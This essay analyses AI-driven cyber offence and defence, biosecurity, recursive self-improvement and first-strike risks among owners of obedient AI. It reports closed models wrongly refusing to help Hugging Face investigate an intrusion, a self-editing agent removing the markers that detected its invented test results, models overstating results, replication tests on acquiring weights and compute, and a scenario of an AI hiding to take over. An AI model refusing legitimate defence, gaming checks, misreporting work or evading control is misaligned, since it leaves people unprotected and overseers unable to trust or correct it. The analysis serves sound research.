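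VulnCheck's count understates how many flaws were fixed. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked it against Anthropic's own figures and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws, including some whose reports they had never answered. The count also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Even so, the 629 fixes cover only about 12 per cent of the 5,087 reported flaws.

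The speed of repairs is limited by the people who must check that a flaw is real, write a report, design a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. Serious flaws that Mythos found took about two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Anthropic later sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them, which left the maintainers to do the checking. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no real vulnerability and six described minor ones.

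Other projects have done better by checking more or by supplying fixes. The security firm Trail of Bits sends proposed fixes with many of its reports, and maintainers had accepted 466 fixes for 2,036 possible bugs, or 23 per cent, according to its *Issues found*. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that confirms every flaw before reporting it, and maintainers had fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws reported. The projects differ too much for a fair comparison, and some of the outstanding reports are recent. But raising the fix rate from 12 per cent to 80 is the difference between the last two columns of the table, and better checking may do more to achieve it than a better model for finding flaws.

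The queue also creates a danger. The number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If similar tools keep finding the same flaws, an attacker with a good open model could also find them during the wait.

### Proofs that remove flaws nobody has found

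AI can also help defenders avoid the race to find individual flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. A computer can check each proof, so users do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. The older proofs for seL4, a secure microkernel, took experts 20 person-years.

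A proof that a program can never make a certain kind of memory error rules out every flaw of that kind, including any that neither side has found. An attacker with a better model gains nothing by searching for them. Such a proof is closer to the finished wall in Garfinkel and Dafoe's example than any amount of bug-hunting is.

However, a proof protects only what it covers. One of the new results applies only to single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip, with inputs up to a set size. A criminal could still steal a password, trick an employee or attack a neighbouring program that nobody has verified. Users also benefit only if they install the verified version, so the supermarket's refrigerators would be no safer.

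### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

Besides finding flaws, defenders have to notice attacks and work out what the attackers did. The clearest test of whether they need open models for this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in, and the company then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine.

The leading closed models refused to help Hugging Face because they misclassified its questions as an attack, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this approach took hours instead of the usual days and kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company's systems. OpenAI's agents did not face this obstacle because OpenAI (2026) had reduced their refusals to measure their full hacking ability.

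Supporters of open models see this incident as a good example of a defender who needed help at once and could not get it from a closed provider. Hugging Face now recommends that organisations have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the incident as proof that every defender should have broad access to AI.

The incident gives weaker support to the letter's claim that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, and the intruders included a model more advanced than any OpenAI had released. GLM-5.2 was still good enough because reconstructing a break-in from records is easier than carrying one out. For a defender, having a model that won't refuse to help may therefore matter more than having the strongest one available.

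Supporters of closed models can point out that OpenAI could deactivate the unreleased model afterwards, which nobody could have done if its weights had been public. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record. If Hugging Face had had that access beforehand, it might not have needed an open model. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

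But vetted access works only for defenders the provider already knows. A small company that discovers an intrusion cannot wait a week for approval, and it may also be unable to run GLM-5.2 itself. Hugging Face had the hardware and more AI experts than almost any other victim would have. Most organisations would need someone else to run the model, whether it was open or closed.

### Why biology is harder to defend

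In biology, an attacker prepares in secret, and most of the defender's work starts only after someone notices the outbreak. An attack that took two years to prepare would therefore still have the advantage over a vaccine that took one year to develop. If AI shortened the attacker's preparation to two months, defenders would have less chance of discovering the plot, but they would face much the same race to contain the outbreak.

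Covid-19 gives an idea of how long that race takes. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines in December, about eleven months later. Getting a first dose to half the world's people took most of another year. Researchers also had a head start from years of work on related viruses.

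Suppose that 100 people are infected when doctors detect a new disease, and that the number doubles every week. After 100 days it would be about two million, and well before eleven months the calculated total would exceed the world's population. If masks, cleaner air and fewer meetings slowed the doubling time to four weeks, the total would be only about 1,200 after 100 days and 350,000 after eleven months. These figures are invented, but they show why other measures are needed to slow the spread until a vaccine is ready. Detecting the disease three weeks earlier, while infections were doubling weekly, would also cut the number of infections at any given time after detection by a factor of eight.

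Better AI would speed up some of this work more than the rest. It might spot an unusual cluster of illness sooner, or design a vaccine in an afternoon. But in 2020 design took only days of the eleven months, and testing and manufacturing took the rest. A software company can copy one repair to a billion machines for almost nothing, but vaccine makers have to produce billions of doses and somebody has to inject them.

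*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein-predicting AI may not easily find cures for toxic agents made with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This evidence is thin, and the trial with novices suggests that the difficulty of laboratory work still stops most would-be attackers. But Amodei's argument does not depend on most attackers succeeding, because a single release of a contagious agent could cause a catastrophe.

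Vaccines also block one route of attack at a time, and there may be far more possible pathogens than anyone can prepare for. Respirators, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs work even against diseases that nobody has identified yet. Like a security proof, they protect against a whole class of attacks, though less completely, and governments can buy them before an attack. If they became cheap enough to protect most workplaces and homes, they could shift the balance in biology a long way towards defence.

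### Who needs access, and how early?

The case for wide access is strongest in fields like cybersecurity, where nearly everyone is a defender. Every hospital, school and shop has software to protect, and no AI company could vet them all. In biology, the defenders who could make most use of a frontier model are vaccine makers, public-health agencies and research laboratories. They are far fewer and easier to identify, so a closed developer could give access to them alone.

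A good laboratory in a poor country might struggle to get approval under such a system. A writer for Semafor considers a ban on open models unenforceable and would rather prepare for a world in which anyone can download a powerful one. That is a sensible reason to buy respirators now, but not a reason to expect that publishing a model would help vaccine makers more than weapon makers.

Early access helps only those defenders who can act before attackers catch up. If a maintainer takes two weeks to fix a software flaw and a typical organisation takes another 43 days to install the fix, the organisation is protected in about two months. That is soon enough, because open models have trailed closed ones at hacking by four months or more. The lead helps much less if the bug report spends three months in a queue, and it doesn't help the owner of a controller that will never get an update. In biology,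 four months would not have been enough to produce a Covid vaccine in 2020, but it could be enough to hand out respirators that a government had already bought.

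## Could self-improvement run away outside a large laboratory?

Small holders have so far had to wait for a large developer to publish each better model, and that wait gives defenders their lead. A holder whose AI could improve itself would not have to wait. If every improvement made the next one come sooner, a small company or even a hobbyist might overtake the large developers. Whether this could happen depends mainly on how fast AI research gets harder and how much of it needs chips that small holders do not have.

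### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AI does all the research that produces better AI, and an AI twice as capable does research twice as fast. Let *r* be the number of times capability doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. But the AI doing the research is twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

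Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6. Taken literally, the formula produces infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so some physical limit would have to end the process. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, so the AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

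A holder with a hundredth of the laboratory's research capacity has the same *r* but starts a hundred times slower:

| *r* | First three doublings at a large laboratory | With a hundredth of its research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 100, 71 and 50 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 100, 100 and 100 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months | 100, 200 and 400 years |

With *r* = 2, the laboratory's AI would be eight times as capable after 26 months as at the start, while the small holder's would be about 1 per cent more capable. The small holder would gain far more by waiting for the laboratory to publish.

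A hundred such holders could match the laboratory if they divided the work and shared every result, but working alone they would mostly rediscover the same easy improvements. The capacity of the largest group that shares its findings therefore matters most, and an open research community could be a large group. Such a community could also pool some of its chips by using methods for training models over the internet.

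### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured *r* for an AI that does all its own research, because no such AI exists. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that it lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, progress would accelerate gently, with successive doublings taking 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months. The second doubling would take almost three years at 0.4 and about seven months at 3.6.

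*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust the existing estimates of *r*. They measure progress by how much computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard, and leave out how much the finished model needs to run. Models that need less computing power to run also speed up the loop, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. The estimates also come from years in which developers' computing power grew rapidly. If some of the progress credited to better software came from more chips, the true *r* is lower.

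Some easy gains can happen only once. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses these examples to explain why each further improvement takes more effort. In its model, the growth of research capacity eventually depends on the slower of two processes: how fast improvements let the same chips do more work, and how fast AI takes over tasks that only humans can currently do. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for a person to choose the next experiment. A hobbyist would run into this problem sooner than a laboratory, which has a team of experts to make those choices.

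*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) breaks the self-improvement loop into three links: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise capability, and how much capability adds to research. Growth runs away if the product of the three is greater than one. The paper estimates that, for this to happen, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of general capability would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort. A rough calculation from the last two years of progress puts the real figure below that. But there is almost no evidence about the third link, because studies of how much AI helps researchers do not report the models' capability in a usable form.

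### Experiments need chips

To find out whether a new training method works, AI researchers usually have to train a model with it, and that takes chips. Suppose a project consists of 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need 50 days for the experiments, so it would only double the pace.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested a less strict formula, in which extra labour can partly make up for a lack of computing power. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports it as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this formula, if AI made researchers ten times as productive and computing power stayed the same, research would go about 3.5 times as fast.

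This makes a runaway harder. When capability doubles but the supply of chips does not, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.46. Each doubling is then faster than the last only if *r* exceeds about 1.8, rather than 1. With *r* = 2, successive doublings would take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months.

A large laboratory can escape this limit by buying more chips. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by the same formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year without AI's help. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that spent $1 million would have about one ten-thousandth of that budget. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests a similar ratio between the computing power AI companies use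 to run their own models and what outsiders use.

AI researchers are expensive to run, even before counting their experiments. By August, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI agents most were each using more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Giving a hundred researchers that much help would cost about $255 million a year. A holder with its own chips would avoid the provider's profit margin, but the chips it used to run AI researchers would not be available for experiments.

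Small experiments can also miss large improvements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, greatly improves models trained with a lot of computing power but helps small ones relatively little. A hobbyist who tested a comparable invention on a small model might discard it.

A better AI researcher might learn more from each experiment, or find improvements that need hardly any experiments. Chips would then limit progress less for everyone, and those with few chips would benefit most. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are only a guess about research as people do it now.

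### What the laboratories report

The leading laboratories have already automated part of the loop. Anthropic published an estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI was at least a collaborator that did large parts of a task, but Claude had full autonomy in none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

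Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records, so they are rough. They also describe who did the work, not how much faster it went. To estimate the speed, METR researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times.

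METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. The public cannot verify much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The benchmarks may also exaggerate the improvement because they measure tasks whose results are easy to check.

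Research can speed up once when AI takes over work that people used to do, then slow down again as it gets harder, so a doubling of pace does not prove that *r* is above one. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it had little confidence in this conclusion. It was also studying a company with billions of dollars to spend on chips, so the conclusion may not apply to smaller developers.

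Individual productivity at Anthropic has risen faster than the company's overall progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa reasoned that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, their total output would have risen by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. By Greenblatt's formula, research as a whole would then be about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable estimate of the rise in researchers' total output, partly because AI tends to write more code than a person would for the same job.

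Researchers disagree about how much more productive people must become for overall progress to double. Kwa's calculation gives 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. If Anthropic is right, the chip limit is severe even for a rich laboratory.

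Ideas matter too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. A small holder with that roadmap could skip many failed experiments, though it would still need chips to run the successful ones.

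### Research without expert guidance

Claude works alongside some of the world's best AI researchers, who choose which problems it works on and notice when it goes wrong. A small operator hoping for runaway self-improvement would need an AI that can work with much less help, and AIs have done badly in tests of this.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

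In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues gave agents a less tidy task, which was to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers with six days and thousands of dollars. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for running AI models unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach, but that would not explain why the agents gave up so early.

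The start-up Prime Intellect ran a similar contest without internet access. Fable 5 and other strong models did much better than weaker ones at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

Models do much better when the method is known. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Even so, OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A small holder could therefore probably use AI to catch up with published techniques before it could use AI to go beyond them. This could change quickly, since these tests used models from mid-2026 and OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

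### Agents that rewrite themselves

An AI agent consists of a model and the supporting code around it, which gives the model tools, stores its notes and determines when it should check its work. Changing this code can improve the agent without any training.

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025. It edits its own supporting code, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which a small company could afford.

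However, the model inside the agent never changed. The first version had only basic tools, and many of the improvements, such as better ways of editing files, were ones that human programmers had already made to other agents. There may be many more improvements of this kind, but the Darwin Gödel Machine does not show that they keep getting easier to find. When the researchers rewarded the agent for no longer inventing test results, one version cheated by removing the markers they used to detect the inventions. A hobbyist who left such a loop running might end up with an agent that does its job worse even though it passes more tests.

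*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* expects this kind of improvement to go much further. It points out that humans went from hunting mammoths to landing on the moon with essentially the same brains, by accumulating tools and knowledge. In its scenario, a freelance programming agent earns money, pays for copies of itself and passes on notes about its mistakes, so its descendants improve without "multi-billion-dollar training runs". The essay calls its stories illustrative and accepts that current agents still need human help when they get stuck. But if it is right about how much tools and notes can do, a shortage of chips for training would protect people much less.

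In November 2026 a team from six American universities let an open model with 27 billion parameters change its own weights, and gave it graded practice problems in mathematics and a place to write code. The model ran on one graphics chip, and a session took a few hours. In eight sessions under the stricter of two procedures, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

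Almost any holder has the resources for that. But each session began from the original weights, so the model never built one improvement on another, and runaway self-improvement would require it to. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The gain was bigger when a strong model edited a weak one. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. This helps people with small models, but the edited model was still far weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

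AI can also find better designs for new models on a modest budget. According to AI Central's *Self-Improvement*, a university system called ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs for one component of language models that beat earlier designs in controlled tests. The system used 20,000 hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $40,000 to $80,000 at recent rental prices. Someone would still have to pay for a large training run to find out whether any of the designs improves a frontier model.

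### Can a model copy itself?

Copying itself to more computers could give an AI more workers and more chips, but would not make it more capable. If a small holder's AI spread to a hundred times as many computers, it could make up for starting out a hundred times slower. However, each copy of a model like Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the most expensive chips on the market.

In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China asked two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, to create separate running copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's in nine of ten. The models already had their own weights and a suitable computer, so the experiment left out the hardest steps.

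AISI covered more of those steps in RepliBench, a set of tests it published in April 2025. The tests measure whether a model can obtain weights, money and computing power, install itself on new machines and keep running there. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest versions. Models had trouble passing the identity checks that companies make before renting out computers, and keeping copies running reliably. In December 2025 AISI reported that two newer models passed more than 60 per cent of its replication tests. None had tried to replicate spontaneously, and AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

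An exact copy has the same abilities as the original, so a lineage can improve by evolution only if copies differ in ways that their descendants inherit. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce with such inherited differences.

The first experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each carried a text, its "genome", which described how to build a new model and served as that model's training material. Errors in reproducing the text acted as mutations. Hintze let a population of 100 models compete for a fixed amount of computing power. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent.

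Another lineage evolved the ability to play a simple game, in which it had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It reached a perfect score after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip. A third lineage carried 100 facts but gained nothing from knowing them, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of the questions. Selection preserved only what helped a model to reproduce or to score. (Whether competition in the wider economy would favour such replicators is a separate question.)

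Hintze then let models copy their weights directly, with small random changes. This worked much worse. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, because the changes broke the copying process faster than selection could remove the broken models. Twelve populations survived by disabling the line of code that caused the mutations, so they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. The populations that kept evolving got only 57 to 60 per cent of the game's trials right on average, up from 50 per cent at the start.

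The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and is one of the smallest available. The model generated text to train an untrained "child" of the same design. The child learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly, but after two billion tokens it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. This took about two days on a rented chip and cost $100 to $200. Training 100 better-taught children on one high-end gaming card would take about four and a half years.

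Hintze concluded that large models do not yet have the resources to reproduce by teaching. Kimi K3 has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, and larger models need more computation to generate each word and to learn from it. A greater obstacle to runaway self-improvement is that the child model knew less than its parent, and Hintze expects every further generation to lose more. The models small enough to reproduce with few resources also could not write a working genome when asked. Five of nine flagship models could, as could two open models with about 30 billion parameters.

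One untested method is for a model to copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on new material. This would avoid having to teach a child model from nothing, as well as the damage done by random changes. AI companies do something similar when they post-train an existing model, so the method can almost certainly produce improvements. But nobody has shown that a model can keep choosing material that makes each successor better at choosing material for the next. Hintze also notes that a current large model could not easily spread in secret, because it needs so much computing power.

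### Why Alexander worries less than in 2015

When Scott Alexander attacked OpenAI's plan to be open, he feared that a hypothetical Dr Amoral could download Dr Good's work and switch on a superhuman AI. In August 2026 he wrote in a footnote on Astral Codex Ten that open models now worry him less, because he and other critics had not known how much AI would depend on computing power and large-scale training. They had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who obtained them "could be their own frontier lab". People who download an open model today can use it but cannot improve it.

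This is broadly right, though "cannot improve" is too strong. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking by post-training alone, and holders with far less money can improve an agent's supporting code. But Z.ai is a well-funded company, and the cheap methods have produced one-off gains rather than a series in which each gain speeds up the next.

Alexander also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are under control, he argues, their owners will have six months to warn everyone and prepare before open models pose the same danger. If self-improvement ran away inside a laboratory, that six-month lead would become a growing gap in ability, because each doubling would take less time than the last. The wider gap would help defenders if the laboratory's AI was trustworthy, but would leave them badly outmatched if it was not.

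His argument would fail if AI learned to do frontier research with few experiments, or if many small holders pooled their chips and results. It would also fail if a laboratory's AI went through several rapid doublings and someone then published or stole its weights, because whoever obtained them would need only enough chips to run the finished model.

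## Would rival owners of self-improving AI strike first?

If several owners get self-improving AIs and all of them are intent-aligned, no AI will turn on its owner, so loss of control is no longer a danger. But an obedient AI will also prepare an attack on its owner's rivals if asked, and each owner knows that the others' AIs would do the same.

### From obedient AI to war

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argued that this situation would probably end in disaster. His argument starts with the claim that the first strong AIs are likely to do what their owners tell them. People who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, and an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to make than one that acts on good values of its own.

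The first owner of a self-improving AI could try to stop anyone else from getting one, which people in AI safety call a "pivotal act". If AI improves fairly slowly, the owner's AI would have to do this by hacking into rival projects and then watching the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail or set off a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. If nobody tries, more and more people will own self-improving AIs.

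Sooner or later, one owner tells an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd imagines the AI building self-copying factories underground or even far from Earth, and using them to become more intelligent and invent weapons until it finds one that will work. Good network security would not stop this, because the AI would be growing out of sight. The first owner to give the order probably wins. Decent owners will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the winner is likely to be one of the worst, and humanity then faces extinction or a permanent dystopia.

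Herd knew of good arguments that this was not inevitable and asked readers for more. After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments owned all the self-improving AIs.

### When a first strike works

Eli Tyre, whose more systematic analysis Herd cites, set out the conditions this argument requires. Some method of attack must either favour the attacker or let a slightly cleverer side beat a better-equipped one. The attacker must also be able to develop it cheaply or quietly, or other countries could notice and stop the work. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but enriching uranium is expensive and hard to hide, and only nine countries have the bomb.

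Tyre expects the conditions to hold because the attacker chooses the method and the defender has to be ready for all of them. If there were 20 possible methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of favouring the attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent. New inventions would keep adding more methods.

However, an attacker can have a very effective weapon and still lose the war. German submarines sank thousands of Allied merchant ships in the First World War, but Germany was defeated. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine in 2022 and failed to conquer it. Herd's argument holds only if an attacker has a way to disable a rival's AI before the rival can respond.

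Whether the rival can prepare a defence in time depends partly on how far behind it is. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models a leader and a follower. The leader's attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. If the follower is four months behind and needs one month to prepare a defence, the leader has five months to prepare its attack. A follower can therefore lose even if a defence takes much less time to prepare than an attack.

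In one of their examples, the lag is probably months, attack and defence take days, and the chance that a single AI ends up dominant is at least 92 per cent. In another, the average lag is 15, the average attack time 30 and the average defence time 3, and the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Spreading AI quickly could therefore prevent some wars, because a follower only slightly behind has time to defend itself.

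Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein were writing about AIs that seek power for themselves, but the timing is the same if the AIs obey human owners. A bigger limitation is that their model treats a finished defence as stopping every attack, however much more capable the attacker is. With runaway self-improvement, a follower a few months behind might be so outmatched that its defence would not work at all.

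### When a peaceful owner attacks

Even an owner with no wish to conquer anybody might strike first out of fear. Suppose this owner values peace and victory in war equally, at 1, and values both a failed strike and being struck by someone else at 0. If a first strike succeeds with probability 0.6, striking is worth 0.6, while waiting is worth 1 minus the chance that somebody else strikes. Striking is the better choice once that chance exceeds 40 per cent.

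If there is one rival with a 1 per cent chance of striking, waiting is worth 0.99, so the owner does not attack. With *m* such rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.99ᵐ, which drops below 0.6 when *m* reaches 51. The owner should then attack, even though each rival is 99 per cent likely to be peaceful.

Suspicion makes a first strike more likely. If each of 40 rivals has a 1 per cent chance of striking, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent, and waiting is still better than attacking. If a rumour raised each rival's chance to 1.5 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 45 per cent, and every owner in the same position would have a reason to attack. Because each owner would know this, they would trust one another even less.

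Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do. This example is more hopeful, because the owner does best by waiting as long as the others seem trustworthy, so reassurance can keep the peace. Reassurance would not work on an owner who valued winning at 2, because striking would then be worth 1.2, more than certain peace. The more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one values winning that highly.

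The figure of 51 also depends on the odd assumption that one strike has the same 60 per cent chance of defeating everybody whether there are two rivals or 200. Suppose instead that the attacker has to disable each of *m* rivals separately, with a chance *s* of success each time, and loses everything if any rival survives. Striking is then worth *s*ᵐ, while waiting is still worth 0.99ᵐ. Striking is better than waiting only if *s* is above 99 per cent, so adding rivals never gives a peaceful owner a reason to attack.

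Whether a first strike could succeed depends a lot on how similar the rivals' systems are. If thousands of owners ran copies of the same open model on the same software, an attacker might use one undiscovered flaw to disable all of them at once. If their systems differed, the attacker would need many separate attacks to work on the same day.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also conclude that more rivals make attacking less attractive, provided that owners can defend themselves, because an attacker has to beat every rival while one good defence protects against them all. Owners who don't know who is ahead have another reason to defend, since if they are behind, their attack may come too late. Suppose that defending uses up a tenth of the value of peace and cuts the chance of a successful strike by each rival from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Defending would then be better than striking until there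 were 406 rivals. This is encouraging for software, where good defences look achievable, but less so for engineered pandemics.

### Could a responsible owner strike first?

One reader saw a contradiction in Herd's essay. If the first attacker will probably win, an early and responsible owner could use the same method to stop AI from spreading. If the method is too weak for that, it could not secure a later attacker's victory either, because somebody would build a new AI and challenge the winner.

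Herd replied that an attack might be possible but very bloody, so scrupulous owners would put it off until someone less scrupulous acted. Herd later came to expect that the first owners would find the danger obvious and would probably act in time, even at some risk. The hope is that they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AI widely to win over other governments, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

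The history of nuclear weapons gives this revised prediction only modest support. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. During that time the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, but the American government did not do so. In the 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and again held back. Governments have been more willing to attack when the target could do little in return, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. An early owner of self-improving AI might therefore act against a small company but not against a nuclear power.

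Rivals who expected to lose their AIs would also have a reason to strike first. In the example, an owner who thought the leader had a 50 per cent chance of acting should attack, because waiting would be worth only 0.5. Sharing the benefits, as Herd suggests, could remove that reason. If losing its AI but receiving a share of the gains were worth 0.7 to the owner instead of 0, waiting would be worth 0.85, which is better than attacking. But the owner would have to believe the promise, and a leader able to enforce such a ban everywhere would be close to a singleton, with all the dangers of unchecked power.

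### Retaliation

Nuclear-armed countries have mostly avoided attacking one another because the victim could hit back. The political scientist James Fearon argues that strong AI is unlikely to change this (in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker would have to destroy almost all of the victim's weapons on the first attempt, with no chance to rehearse. The victim could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, make some decisions at random or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

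Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that grew enormously rich through AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival that had fallen far behind.

Retaliation can make a large difference in the first-strike example. If half of all successful strikes led to retaliation that wiped out the winner's gains, striking would be worth only 0.3, and a peaceful owner would need 120 rivals, not 51, before attacking made sense. But if an owner could attack in secret and, after a failure, return to a slightly damaged peace worth 0.9, striking would be worth 0.96 and would make sense with only five rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making a failed attack worse for the attacker, which requires finding out who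 was responsible.

The nuclear record gives a rough idea of how rarely countries strike when they expect retaliation. Nuclear-armed countries have had their weapons for a combined 500 years or so, and none has launched a nuclear attack on another. If each country had a 1 per cent chance of launching one every year, the chance of seeing no attacks in that time would be below 1 per cent. The true rate was therefore probably lower, though luck may have played a part.

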